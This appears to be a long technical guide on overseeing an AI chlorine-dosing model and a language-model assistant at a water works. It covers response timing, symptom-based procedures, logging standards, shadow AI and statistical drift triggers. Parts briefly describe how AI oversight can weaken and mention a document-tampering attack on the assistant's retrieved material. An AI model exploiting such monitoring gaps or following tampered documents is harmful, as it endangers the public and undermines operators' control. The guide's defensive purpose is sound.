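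The method carries over to a utility with little change. Carlucci and colleagues say that the same steps apply to any specific deployment of this kind once the analyst substitutes its own controls and data, and nothing in the steps depends on the process being software. The counts of 50 findings and four missing executors don't estimate what a water company would find. The usual remedy of stopping the AI doesn't carry over either, because it would leave the water works without a dose, whereas a developer would lose only some work. The utility has a large advantage in being able to measure its hazard, since no instrument can measure Carlucci and colleagues' main example, a mismatch between a model's capabilities and its safeguards.

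They caution that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. The methods let others audit these judgements but don't remove them. They also had a language model propose accident scenarios, and warn that this may have skewed which ones they considered. A utility should therefore not treat one engineer's table as complete. A second person, preferably someone who works nights, could draw up another without seeing the first, and the rows that differ would be the ones to discuss.

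### How long they have

One dangerous action in the developer study is a shutdown order that arrives after the agent has done harm. According to Carlucci and colleagues, this can happen because the organisation takes too long to decide or because the warning sits in a queue before anyone sees it. In either case the order is correct, but a procedure that specified only the action would not have prevented the harm.

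The limit at the water works is the process safety time, the time between a fault and the harm it causes if nobody acts. Here it is 40 minutes, from a wrong dose until that water leaves the tank. The detection-to-containment time has to be shorter. Thapa and colleagues divide it into seven parts, and when these happen one after another the condition is:

detection + validation + interpretation + escalation + decision + action + confirmation < process safety time

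Suppose version 14 sets the first bad dose at 3:00 and the operator is in the control room.

| Part | What happens | Minutes | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The analyser gives its first low reading | 5 | 3:05 |
| Validation | Two more low readings confirm the alarm | 10 | 3:15 |
| Interpretation | The operator checks the analyser and the pump | 5 | 3:20 |
| Escalation | None, because the operator has authority to act | 0 | 3:20 |
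| Decision | The operator decides what to do | 5 | 3:25 |
| Action | The operator switches dosing to the flow rule and closes the outlet | 2 | 3:27 |
| Confirmation | A new reading shows the effect of the switch | 5 | 3:32 |

The total is 32 minutes, which leaves eight to spare. Confirmation can't be much faster, because the analyser doesn't register a new dose for five minutes.

If the operator is at the far end of the site and takes 15 minutes to get back, the total rises to 47 minutes. The outlet then closes at 3:42, two minutes after under-chlorinated water starts flowing to the town.

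A better detector would not solve this. Even if the works detected the bad dose instantly, the total would fall only to 42. Thapa and colleagues point out more generally that a fast detector can still fail if it produces too many false alarms or leaves staff unsure how to contain the problem.

Calling the operator at the first low reading instead of the third would help more, because the 15-minute wait would overlap with the 10 minutes of validation and the total would be 37 minutes. That fits the time available, but it would not if the operator took 18 minutes instead of 15. It would also mean calling somebody back for every stray reading, which would likely teach people to respond slowly. With one person on duty at night, the switch has to be automatic.

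If the plant controller handled every step after the third reading automatically, it would finish by 3:17, but a broken analyser could then cut off the town's water before anyone had looked at the analyser. The two extra readings don't protect against this, since a broken analyser can give the same wrong reading three times.

The engineer can separate the two halves of the action because a needless switch to the flow rule does little harm, while a needless closure of the outlet could do a lot. The plant controller can switch to the flow rule at once, then wait the ten minutes that the budget already allows for checking and deciding. It can then close the outlet at 3:25 unless the operator has cancelled the closure. If the operator never arrives, the total is still 32.

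### The finished procedure

The procedure now fits in a table. Its alarm threshold of 0.5 mg/L is a placeholder, and the works would have to derive the actual value from its own data.

| Element | Low chlorine after dosing |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Three chlorine readings in a row below 0.5 mg/L |
| Responsible | The plant controller. The operator on duty may cancel the outlet closure without asking anyone, but may not return dosing to version 14 |
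| Action | Start the flow rule, then disconnect version 14 from dosing and call the operator. Ten minutes after the third reading, close the outlet unless the operator has tested the tank water by hand and found at least 0.5 mg/L |
| Time limit | Dosing switched within 2 minutes of the third reading, outlet closed within 12, effect confirmed within 17 |
| Record | Readings, doses and model version; times of the switch and closure; the result of the hand test and who did it |
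| End condition | The outlet reopens when the operator has corrected the held water and both the analyser and a hand test show at least 0.5 mg/L. Version 14 stays off until a named manager approves its return |

If the reading is still low after the switch, the flow rule isn't working either, and the operator has to set the dose by hand with the outlet closed. This case needs its own page. So does an analyser stuck at a healthy value, because the trigger would never occur and staff would find the problem only through a routine hand test. The engineer can use the STPA scenarios to identify which pages are missing.

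In this procedure, human oversight is reduced to a ten-minute period in which one person with a test kit can overrule one action. That is much less than the term suggests, but a person working alone at three in the morning could do it.

### Procedures that start from symptoms

The trigger doesn't mention AI, and the plant controller can act before anyone finds out what is wrong with version 14. The nuclear industry adopted the same idea after the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. According to *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (Lochbaum, 2016), workers before then had to diagnose the cause of an accident to know which steps to follow. Even a correct diagnosis didn't help much if the equipment the procedure called for wasn't working.

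The industry rewrote its emergency procedures around symptoms, meaning readings that show the state of the plant whatever caused it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes its part of this work in *Task HF4*. The objective was for operators to control an upset without first diagnosing the event that started it. Lochbaum explains that under the new guidelines, workers repeatedly check key measurements so that they respond to the present situation and can use equipment repaired in the meantime. Close, Lash and Hemming report that the industry's success with these procedures led managers of the Advanced Test Reactor, a US Department of Energy facility, to restructure their own in the same way.

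The case for this approach is at least as strong with AI. Falling chlorine could come from model drift, tampering, a failed sensor or a change in the water, and an operator is unlikely to be able to tell a drifted model from a sabotaged one within half an hour. But the approach depends on having a symptom to measure and an action that is safe for most of its causes. The dosing model meets both conditions, but a wrong instruction from the drafting assistant doesn't change any readings until somebody follows it, so somebody has to check it first.

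Nuclear plants also tested the new procedures on simulators. The validation plan that OEI prepared for the Nine Mile Point 1 plant in New York covers accident scenarios, the choice and training of participants, checklists for each scenario, questionnaires for the operators, and a way to resolve every discrepancy the exercises exposed. Plants still validate procedures this way. *Experiences in Systematic Approach to Procedures Validation in Simulator* (Moyano de las Heras, Arroyo Zapata and Hervás Martín, 2021) describes how the Spanish company Tecnatom independently reviewed and validated the emergency procedures of the Slovenian plant NEK to make sure they properly incorporated newly installed systems.

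The change was slow and difficult. In December 1982 the NRC required every plant to submit a plan for producing its new procedures, and in 1984 it began audits. By 1986 it was warning the industry that many plants were not developing or implementing the procedures properly. In early 1988 it stopped evaluating whether plants had complied with their plans and focused instead on whether the procedures were technically adequate and usable. Problems persisted. At one plant, inspectors judged the emergency procedures generally adequate but found that the plant had not rigorously verified and validated them or properly resolved earlier findings (NRC, 1994).

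An AI regulator that required every utility to have written procedures could repeat this history. Inspectors would find it easiest to check whether the documents exist and follow the approved format, and the NRC took about five years to move beyond that kind of check.

### When the work differs from the page

A common objection to written procedures is that they never match real work. Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, which is how procedure writers suppose a job goes, from work as done. On this view, procedures leave out the adjustments that keep a plant running, and staff who learn to follow them may stop using their judgement.

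Carlucci and colleagues explored the first part of this with a third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), a way to study how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident even when nothing fails. In one pattern they describe, the AI developer slowly loses control. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, and the exceptions accumulate. They remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The review requirements stay the same while the amount of code to review grows. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but the safeguards all weaken together because they are under the same pressures. In another pattern, the developer upgrades the model overnight while the monitoring remains tuned to the old one.

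Both patterns could easily occur at a utility, but they are still hypotheses. FRAM requires direct observation of people at work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, so by their own account they modelled work as imagined.

The nuclear industry provides firmer evidence. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC surveyed American plants about their severe accident guidelines, which are meant to limit damage once a reactor core is failing. Lochbaum reports that every plant had the guidelines, but only 75 per cent had updated them to reflect changes to the plant, 60 per cent had used them in exercises, and 47 per cent had administrative controls to keep them current. Under the guidelines at Watts Bar 1 in Tennessee, operators were to turn on equipment that removes explosive hydrogen, but the owner had stopped testing and maintaining it and planned to remove it. The water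 works could have the same problem with an outlet valve that nobody has closed for years.

Lochbaum also reports that the NRC put considerable effort into a second set of guidelines, for preventing core damage. It checked that applicants for operator licences could use them, that retraining kept up their skill, and that plants corrected any deficiencies. It made almost no effort to check the severe accident guidelines. The contrast suggests that documents stop matching the plant when nobody uses or inspects them, and that a company can largely prevent this. However, this is not a controlled comparison, and Lochbaum, who once taught the severe accident guidelines to NRC staff, was writing as a critic of the agency. He also notes that workers at Fukushima had both kinds of guidelines and still could not save three reactor cores.

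There is less evidence for the second part of the objection, that procedures discourage judgement. Neither Carlucci and colleagues nor Lochbaum tested whether operators judge worse when they have a written procedure. The procedures in use before Three Mile Island seem to have relied too much on judgement, since operators had to make a difficult judgement about causes before they could act. The 1994 inspectors complained that one plant's guidance permitted staff to deviate from the approved strategy, which is the freedom that defenders of judgement want.

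Whether a person should be free to deviate from a procedure probably depends on what they know that its author didn't. An operator who has just tested the water by hand has information that the plant controller lacks, so the procedure at the works lets the operator cancel the closure. It doesn't let an operator put the model back in charge merely because they feel that version 14 is fine, since that feeling gives them no such information.

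Judgement also takes time and attention. The NRC planned a standard for companies that wanted to solve a safety problem by giving operators more work instead of changing the equipment. It would have required the companies to verify that the extra work did not overload anyone. A water company needs to make the same check if it writes a separate procedure for every AI fault and each one gives a job to the same night operator.

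The best protection against a procedure that doesn't match the real work is to watch that work and measure it. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that auditors check operational figures such as the time from alert to intervention and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. The water works could record how long each part of the 32 minutes takes in every alarm and drill. If the five-minute check regularly takes nine minutes, the outlet will close before the operator has time to decide, and the engineer should change the procedure instead of telling the operator to hurry.

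## Logging what an investigator and the next shift will need

The low-chlorine procedure has a row for its record, but the record starts only when the alarm sounds. The dose that caused the low chlorine went into the water at 3:00, before any alarm. To find out why that dose was low, an engineer needs a routine record of all 288 doses the works gives each day.

"Be transparent" and "keep logs" don't specify what a technician should put in that record. The works could store every alarm and every requested dose for a year and still not know whether the pump had delivered the dose version 14 requested. The engineer can again work backwards, starting from the questions people will have the next morning. An investigator will want to know what happened and why, and the day shift will want to know what is running now and what to leave alone.

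### One record for one dose

Suppose the works opened its second source at 2:58, and the instrument that measures organic matter had been stuck since 1:40 on a value typical of the first source. The record of the 3:00 dose might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the 3:00 dose |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Dose 37 of the day, 03:00:00 UTC |
| Model and settings | Version 14, with checksums of the model file and the settings file |
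| Inputs and quality flags | Flow 1,100 m³ an hour (good); second source 60 per cent of flow (good); organic matter 1.0 mg/L (stale, unchanged since 01:40) |
| Output | 0.9 mg/L |
| Confidence | Expected chlorine at the analyser: 0.8 mg/L, give or take 0.1 |
| Limits applied | 0.8 to 2.5 mg/L, last revised before the second source; request passed |
| What the plant did | Pump delivered 0.9 mg/L; analyser read 0.1 mg/L at 03:05 |
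| Accepted or overridden by | Plant controller, automatically; no person reviewed it |

A checksum is a short number, calculated from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file. It matters because a technician can retune a model without renaming it. If the log entry were only "dosing model", an engineer comparing this winter with last could not separate version 13's doses from version 14's.

The table shows that the pump delivered what version 14 requested, so the pump is not at fault. The request was within the limits, so the controller did not reject it. The table also shows that the water used up 0.7 mg/L more chlorine than the model predicted, and that one of the model's inputs was stale. Without the quality flag, the engineer would see a plausible figure for organic matter and have no reason to doubt it.

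A broken analyser could have produced the same entry in the table, so the procedure includes a hand test to check the reading.

It also doesn't prove that the stale input caused the low dose. To find out, the engineer can run a copy of version 14 on the recorded inputs, then run it again with the organic matter corrected to a laboratory figure. If the second run outputs a dose of about 1.6 mg/L, the stuck instrument explains the underdose and the works should repair the instrument. If the second run still outputs 0.9, version 14 can't handle water from the second source, so replacing the instrument won't fix the underdose.

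This replay is also a good test of the log. The engineer can rerun any ordinary day and check that all 288 doses come out the same. If they don't, the model is using something the works isn't recording.

### Explanations are not causes

A vendor may offer to log an explanation with each dose, for example that low organic matter accounted for most of the model's decision. Here that explanation would describe the model's arithmetic correctly, but it would not show that the instrument was stuck. If someone copied it into the incident report under "cause", investigators would look for unusually clean water instead of a faulty instrument.

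CISA and ASD's ACSC encourage companies to explore explanation tools but consider it an open question whether the techniques are adequate for OT. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites several studies in which explanations did not reliably get people to rely on an AI system to the degree it deserved. It is a perspective piece with no new experiment, but its caution applies here. The works can log explanations in a separate field, with the name and version of the tool that produced them, but it should record a cause only on the basis of a replay or a physical test.

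### A grid standard with numbers in it

Electricity companies already have a logging rule that a technician can follow. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid. Its disturbance monitoring standard, PRC-002-5, took effect in the United States on 1 April 2025 (NERC, 2025). Quebec's reliability coordinator reproduces the full text in *Normes de fiabilité et leur annexe Québec* (Coordonnateur de la fiabilité, 2026). The right-hand column below gives placeholder figures for the water works.

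| | PRC-002-5 | Water works |
|---|---|---|
| Clock accuracy | Within 2 milliseconds of UTC | Within 1 second of UTC |
| Short records of faults | At least 16 samples per cycle of the current, starting at least two cycles before the trigger | Readings every second, starting two hours before an alarm |
| Continuous records | At least 960 samples a second taken in and 30 values a second recorded | One record for every dose |
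| Retrievable for | 10 days, counting the day of recording | 2 years |
| Delivery on request | Within 30 days, in a named file format | Same day, in a named file format |
| If the recorder fails | Restore it within 90 days, or submit a corrective plan by then and carry it out | Alarm after two missing records |

The rule on failed recorders contains all six elements of an executable procedure. The trigger is the discovery of a failure, and the owner of the equipment is responsible. The table lists the action and the time limit. The owner must keep dated evidence, and the duty ends when recording works again or the owner has completed the plan. An auditor can also measure how far a company falls short in other respects. For example, a company commits a violation in the most severe class if it has position data for 60 per cent or less of the circuit breakers it should be recording.

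The weakness in this rule is that the 90 days begin only on "discovery" of the failure, so they never begin if nobody checks the recorder. At the water works, 90 days would be 25,920 doses, so a computer there should count the records and raise the alarm automatically. Dosing should continue in the meantime, because chlorinating the town's water is more important than keeping records.

NERC requires transmission owners to use a set method to choose which points on the grid need recorders, and to repeat the exercise at least every five years. The works could similarly keep full records for the dosing model and less detailed ones for a model that only forecasts when a pump will need new bearings.

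PRC-002 requires recordings of voltages, currents, power flows and breaker positions, whatever caused them to change. It doesn't require a record of what an AI system was doing. If a model opened a breaker, the recording would give the time to within 2 milliseconds but not the model's version or inputs. A power company would also need to log the AI system's activity, with clocks accurate enough to match the two records.

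### Clocks that disagree

In its technical rationale for the standard, NERC (2023) explains that synchronised timestamps on breaker movements and waveforms make it possible to reconstruct a disturbance precisely. One cycle of the North American grid lasts about 17 milliseconds, so a clock error of a tenth of a second could put events in the wrong order.

How accurate a clock must be depends on what the record is for, and grid engineers have set very different requirements. EPRI's *Disturbance Monitoring Requirements in IEEE 2800-2022 and NERC Reliability Std PRC-028* (2024) compares two standards for equipment that connects to the grid through inverters, such as solar farms and batteries. NERC's PRC-028 requires clocks accurate to 1 millisecond for the plant as a whole and 100 milliseconds for individual units, while IEEE 2800 requires clocks a thousand times more accurate in both cases.

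Events at the water works are minutes apart, so clocks accurate to one second are enough, but a neglected clock can be off by much more. Suppose the analyser's clock is ten minutes slow. The low reading taken at 3:05 is then stamped 2:55, three minutes before the second source opened, and an investigator would reasonably conclude that the new water couldn't have caused it. Local time creates another problem. On the night the clocks go back, an hour repeats and 12 doses have the same timestamps as 12 others. Recording times in UTC avoids this.

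### The standard for AI logs

The closest thing to PRC-002 for AI is ISO/IEC 24970, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing. The draft circulated for voting, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists the typical parts of a log entry: a timestamp, the source, a code for the type of event, the data and a severity indicator. A timestamp should be as accurate as is "appropriate" for the event and its role. Inputs and outputs relevant to detecting an event must be logged at a frequency that is technically feasible and lets the company manage the risk.

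That isn't specific enough for an engineer to set a clock. But the draft covers every kind of AI system, and ISO and IEC acknowledge in the introduction that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. The draft instead requires technical documentation that justifies the criteria for logging an event and the accuracy of the timestamps, and specifies what happens if the log's memory fills up. A buyer could ask a vendor for this documentation.

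The German engineering association VDE summarises the later clauses in *EU AI Act* (VDE, 2025). Normal operation, automated monitoring or human intervention triggers logging. The required contents are mostly about errors, including codes, severity, retries, fallback, escalation and recovery. Version 14 raised no error at 3:00 because it received numbers and returned a number. The draft's triggers for unusual inputs and drift might have caught the underdose if the works had configured them, but recording every dose is simpler.

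Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. The British edition of the companion, BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), dates from 28 May. An online catalogue entry for the ISO/IEC draft lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date of its European version. If that date holds, water companies will have less than six months with the finished text before the EU AI Act's logging duty applies to them.

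### How much to keep, and for how long

Storage is hardly a constraint for the dosing model. If each record takes 4 kilobytes, the log will grow by just over 1 megabyte a day, or about 420 megabytes a year, so the works should store every input in full. The logging software should run on the same machine as the model, because the plant controller may not have enough memory for it.

A model that monitors motor vibration may take in thousands of samples a second, so the company might store a reference to the data in the plant's archive instead of a second copy. This takes less storage but is riskier, because archives often compress old readings and staff sometimes correct them. The reference may then lead to a value that the model never received. A checksum of the original data would reveal the change but couldn't recover the original values.

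One record every five minutes also misses what happens between doses, such as a pump that stops for a minute. The grid standard requires data from before the trigger, and the works can do the same by keeping the last two hours of second-by-second readings and saving them permanently when an alarm sounds. After the third low reading at 3:15, the saved data would go back to 1:15 and include the moment the organic matter instrument stuck.

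Keeping logs for ten days may be enough on the grid, where a serious disturbance is usually obvious at once and someone soon asks for the data. Drift, however, can take months to notice. If logs were kept only for the EU's six-month minimum, an engineer could not compare this January's water with last January's. Two years of dosing records would still fit on a memory stick. The case for long retention is weaker for the assistant, because its logs contain what staff typed. According to VDE's summary of the ISO/IEC draft, companies should keep logs long term only where regulation or law requires it.

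### Keeping records intact and getting them out

An investigator has to know that nobody, including the people whose decisions are under investigation, has edited the records. The account that runs version 14 should be able to add records but not change or delete them. The works can also include in each record a checksum of the previous one. Anyone who alters the 3:00 entry then has to recalculate the checksum in every later entry, and a copy of the latest checksum on a separate computer would expose even that. These measures don't make the records accurate, because they also preserve a wrong reading from a stuck instrument.

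Engineers and investigators need to use logs outside the control network, but a connection that lets them fetch the logs may also let an attacker in. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and nobody outside has standing access. For data that crosses into business networks, they recommend one-way transfer through a staging area that the company audits. Some companies enforce one-way transfer in hardware with a data diode, a link that has a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other.

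With one-way transfer, the receiving system can't request a lost record again. Numbering the records partly solves this, because the system can detect a gap when dose 36 is followed by dose 38, and staff can then fetch number 37 from the plant's own copy. Clocks are an exception to the one-way rule, since the time has to come from outside. A satellite receiver on the roof can supply it without an internet link.

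### What to record for the assistant

The language-model assistant needs a longer record. Its answers vary, so a replay may not reproduce the one the operator saw, and the works has to save that text. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on AI safety, say that developers should build logs that capture an agent's inputs, the tools it calls, the parameters it passes to them, its outputs, the outcomes and its reasoning traces, which are the intermediate text in which a model works through a task. Like explanations, reasoning traces belong in their own field and not under "cause".

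For the works' assistant, the additional fields would be:

- the operator's prompt, word for word
- each passage the assistant retrieved, with the document's version and the time of retrieval
- each tool call, with its parameters and result
- the assistant's own machine identity, and the person on whose behalf it was acting
- the model version as the vendor reports it, or "not disclosed"
- what the operator did with the draft, and why, in the operator's own words

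If someone tampered with a document, as in the attack Thapa and colleagues imagined, the retrieved passages would be the main evidence. If the log held only the title "Dosing manual", an investigator might open the manual after somebody had restored the correct text and find nothing wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a related failure without any attacker, in which a system cites a real document that doesn't support its conclusion. Logging the exact passage lets a reader check whether it supports the conclusion.

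The assistant needs its own identity in the shift log for the same reason that version 14 needs one in the plant controller's log. Bengio and colleagues describe agents that carry proof of their own identity and of the authority a particular user has given them, so that a record can include both.

Kasneci and Kasneci suggest asking operators for reasons in their own words. This takes time, but one sentence per accepted instruction is probably manageable. If the outlet is about to close at three in the morning, the operator should act first, then write the sentence and record the time of writing next to it.

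These records are also valuable to attackers. Bengio and colleagues cite a warning from Google that agent logs become targets for attack because they may contain sensitive inputs and tool parameters. An outsider who read a year of prompts would learn a good deal about how the works runs and what its staff worry about. The works should keep its own copy, made where the traffic leaves its network, and restrict who can read it.

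### AI use that never reaches the log

All of this assumes that staff use the assistant the company gave them. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 senior people at 27 Australian operating companies (ten in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications) between December 2025 and April 2026. Interviewees at all but one company described shadow AI, the use of AI tools outside the company's controls. The exception had blocked unapproved tools early on. One interviewee put usage at "close to 80 or 90%" of people.

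Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft documents, look up regulations, write code and summarise reports. Interviewees reported no unsanctioned agents and no use in safety-critical control. The researchers, who work at the same agency as Thapa and colleagues and overlap with that team, did not aim for a representative sample. They relied on what managers knew or suspected, and managers may not hear about everything that happens on a night shift, so the percentages are guesses. But so many executives are unlikely to have invented a problem that reflects badly on their own controls.

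At the water works, a missing log entry is therefore weak evidence that an operator did not use AI. If the log has no record of the operator consulting the assistant before changing a set point, the operator may still have asked a chatbot on a phone. Some of the material that the approved assistant retrieves may also have come from a public chatbot, since one interviewee said that staff used informal AI tools to generate training materials.

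Monitoring software recovers part of this. One company's software recorded more than 1,300 possible data leaks in a month, and another's logs showed a huge volume of documents going into ChatGPT. Such software can show that a file left the company, but not necessarily what advice came back or whether anybody acted on it. Several interviewees warned that blocking the tools may make the log less complete, because people can switch to their own phones, which the company can't monitor. Approved alternatives reduced unapproved use at some companies but didn't end it.

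A plant could add a question to the form for any manual change, asking whether the person used an AI tool and, if so, which one. People will answer honestly only if the company doesn't punish them for saying yes. The company might reasonably forbid using chatbots for dosing decisions and still promise not to discipline anyone for reporting that they used one.

The interviews also point to a problem with approved tools. One interviewee complained that vendors "change the model whenever they want" and don't disclose which model is running. The version field would be blank on every record for such a product, so an engineer could not tell whether an odd answer in March came from the same model as the good ones in February. The company can ask for a contract term requiring notice of model changes. Until it gets one, it could ask the assistant the same ten questions every morning and save the answers,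 which would give a rough date for a large change.

### Records that nobody reads

The dosing model alone will produce 105,120 records a year, and no one will read them. A computer can do the routine review by checking every day that there are 288 records, that the clocks agree and that no input has been stale for more than an hour. The check for stale inputs would have flagged the organic matter instrument at 2:40, twenty minutes before the first bad dose.

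The day shift needs something much shorter than the log. A handover note for that night might be: "Flow rule dosing since 3:17. Version 14 off; do not restart without the named manager's approval. Outlet closed at 3:25. Organic matter instrument stuck since 1:40, not yet repaired." Software can fill in the times, but the operator should write the last line, because it depends on what they found when they checked the instrument.

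People also have to practise using the full records. Once a month, somebody who wasn't on shift could pick a dose at random and try, within 15 minutes, to work out from the records alone what version 14 received, what it requested, what the pump delivered and who could have stopped it. If they have to phone a colleague to find out, the works should add the colleague's answer to the record.

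## Setting the conditions that trigger action

On the night the organic matter instrument stuck, the low-chlorine procedure did not start until the third low reading, at 3:15, although the log already contained signs of trouble. The procedure would also miss slow faults. A model that underdoses slightly, and by a little more each week, could take months to bring a reading below 0.5 mg/L. To catch these faults, the works needs more triggers, and an engineer has to choose a number for each.

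### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Condition at the water works | When it would have fired that night | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Three chlorine readings in a row below 0.5 mg/L | 3:15 | Low-chlorine procedure |
| Unfamiliar inputs | A combination of inputs unlike those in the training data | 3:00, before dosing | Dose by the flow rule |
| Disagreement with an independent estimate | Requested dose more than 0.5 mg/L from the flow rule's | 3:00, if the flow rule called for more than 1.4 mg/L | Dose by the flow rule |
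| Falling accuracy | Average daily prediction error moving away from zero | Not that night | An engineer investigates the next working day |

The physical limit is the most dependable trigger because it works whatever the cause, but it fires only after the water is already bad. CISA and ASD's ACSC say companies can move from fixed set points to anomaly detection as their processes mature. The works should add anomaly detection triggers and keep the physical limit.

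Checking each input against its own range would have missed the problem at 3:00. A 60 per cent share from the second source was normal, and so was 1.0 mg/L of organic matter. But the two don't normally occur together, because the second source carries more organic matter. A statistic called Hotelling's T² measures how unusual a combination is. For two inputs it is

T² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

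where each z is the number of standard deviations an input lies from its average in the training data, and r is the correlation between the two inputs. Suppose r is 0.9, the second source's share is 1.5 standard deviations above its average and organic matter is 1.5 below. T² is then 45. If both inputs were 1.5 above, T² would be only 2.4. With bell-shaped data, about 1 in 370 ordinary combinations would exceed a limit of 11.8, so 45 is far outside it.

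An unusual input may be harmless. Clalit Health Services uses a model to identify patients at risk of hospitalisation. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in one laboratory value in mid-2023, but the value apparently carried too little weight to affect the predictions much. Predictions can also go wrong while the inputs look ordinary. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* (Leung, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in how the inputs relate to the output. If a new kind of algae made each milligram of organic matter use up more chlorine, every input at the works would look ordinary, but the doses would be too low.

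The third trigger needs an estimate that doesn't depend on whatever might have misled the model. The flow rule qualifies because it doesn't use the organic matter instrument. A second model trained on the same data would probably have made the same mistake as version 14. But the works installed version 14 because the flow rule handles changing water badly, so some disagreement between them is a sign that the model is working properly. The engineer should look up how much the two usually differ and set the limit above that.

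### A control chart for sudden change

Version 14 logs the chlorine level it expects at the analyser. Five minutes after each dose, the works can therefore calculate the prediction error, which is the measured level minus the expected one. A control chart compares each error with fixed limits:

limits = μ ± Lσ

Here μ is the average error when everything is working, σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and L is the number of standard deviations an error can be from μ before the chart signals. If μ is 0, σ is 0.1 mg/L and L is the usual 3, the limits are ±0.3 mg/L. At 3:05 the analyser read 0.1 mg/L when version 14 predicted 0.8, an error of −0.7, so the chart would have signalled ten minutes before the third low reading.

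A larger L means fewer false alarms but slower detection. If α is the chance that an ordinary reading falls outside the limits, false alarms come 1/α readings apart on average. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* gives this as about 370 readings when L is 3, which at the works means one false alarm every 31 hours. Raising L to 4 would stretch this to about 55 days. But if the doses suddenly began to leave the chlorine 0.3 mg/L too low, the chart would take about six readings to signal instead of two, using up half an hour of the 40 minutes available.

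### A cumulative sum for slow drift

A control chart judges each reading separately, so it is poor at noticing many small errors in the same direction. A cumulative sum adds them up. For errors on the low side it is

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ − yᵢ − k), where yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/σ

The sum C starts at zero, xᵢ is the latest error, and the alarm sounds when C exceeds a limit h. A matching sum covers errors on the high side. The allowance k is how large an error must be before it adds to the sum, and engineers usually set it to half the shift they want to detect. A larger k makes the chart less sensitive to small shifts. A larger h means fewer false alarms but a longer wait for true ones.

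*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the average number of readings each kind of chart takes before it signals. The third method in the table, an exponentially weighted average, weights recent readings more heavily than old ones.

| True shift in the average error | Control chart (L = 3) | Cumulative sum (k = 0.5, h = 5) | Weighted average (40 per cent weight on the newest reading) |
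|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 58 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 | 13 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The cumulative sum detects a shift of one standard deviation with about a quarter as many readings as the control chart, and it gives fewer false alarms. It is slightly slower for large shifts, so companies often run both. The weighted average is a reasonable compromise for a plant that runs only one method.

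Applying the cumulative sum to every dose would still give the works a false alarm every 465 readings, or about every day and a half. For drift over weeks, it makes more sense to chart the average of each day's 288 errors. False alarms would then come about 15 months apart if the daily averages were independent.

The engineer needs a new σ for this chart. Successive errors are correlated, because the water at 3:05 is much like the water at 3:00, and *Mathematical and Algorithmic Advances in Machine Learning for Statistical Process Control* points out that averages then vary more than the simple formula predicts. That formula assumes independent errors and gives a standard deviation of 0.1/√288, or about 0.006 mg/L, for a daily average. If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring errors and fades steadily with the time between them, the right figure is about 0.025 mg/L. An engineer who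 used 0.006 would get frequent false alarms.

Suppose that version 14 begins to leave the chlorine 0.04 mg/L lower than it predicts, which is 1.6 standard deviations of the daily average. Each day adds 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1 to the sum, which reaches 5.5 on the fifth day and sets off the alarm. A control chart on the same daily averages has its limits at 0.075 mg/L and would probably not have signalled yet. The water is still safe, so the engineer has time to find out why the model is drifting, or whether the analyser is drifting instead. The engineer can use a series of hand tests to tell which it is, since the chart doesn't show this.

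When staff return a repaired model to service, they can start the sum at h/2 instead of zero, in case the repair didn't work. According to the same chapter, this cuts the average time to detect a one-σ shift from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the average run between false alarms shortens only from 465 readings to 430.

### Working out the false alarms

A monitor that takes a reading every five minutes, or 288 a day, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good doses gives about three false alarms a day. Acting only on two flags in a row would reduce false alarms but delay action by five minutes. If readings were independent, the chance of a false pair would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which comes to about one false alarm in 35 days.

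The independence assumption fails here too. Whatever caused a false flag, such as an air bubble in the analyser or a patch of unusual water, is often still there five minutes later. If half of all false flags are followed by another, the works would get about five false alarms a week instead of one every five weeks. Requiring a third flag would only halve that number and would take another five minutes.

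A second analyser would help more than a third reading, because the works could compare the two analysers' readings immediately. The analysers would need separate sample lines, since a blockage in a shared line would distort both readings.

Correlation affects the statistical charts as well. *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025) simulated a chart designed to give one false alarm in 370 readings and found that false alarms became more frequent as the correlation rose. *The CHEWMA Chart*, on monitoring the air around cultural heritage, says that ignoring the correlation makes the limits too narrow, and that charts that accumulate information from past readings, such as the cumulative sum, are particularly sensitive to this. It suggests either predicting each reading from earlier ones and charting the prediction error, or adjusting the limits.

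Theoretical rates can also overestimate the number of alarms. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* applied control-chart rules to AI that outlines organs and tumours for radiotherapy. The rules flagged 3.0 per cent of outlines, compared with the 4.6 per cent expected if the data were normally distributed. The safest way for the works to find its own rate is to remove the known faults from last year's 105,120 records, run each proposed trigger over the rest and count the alarms.

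Even an accurate count of false alarms doesn't show how far to trust an alarm. That also depends on how common the fault is. If a fraction p of doses are faulty, and the monitor flags a fraction s of faulty doses and f of good ones, then

chance that a flagged dose is faulty = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

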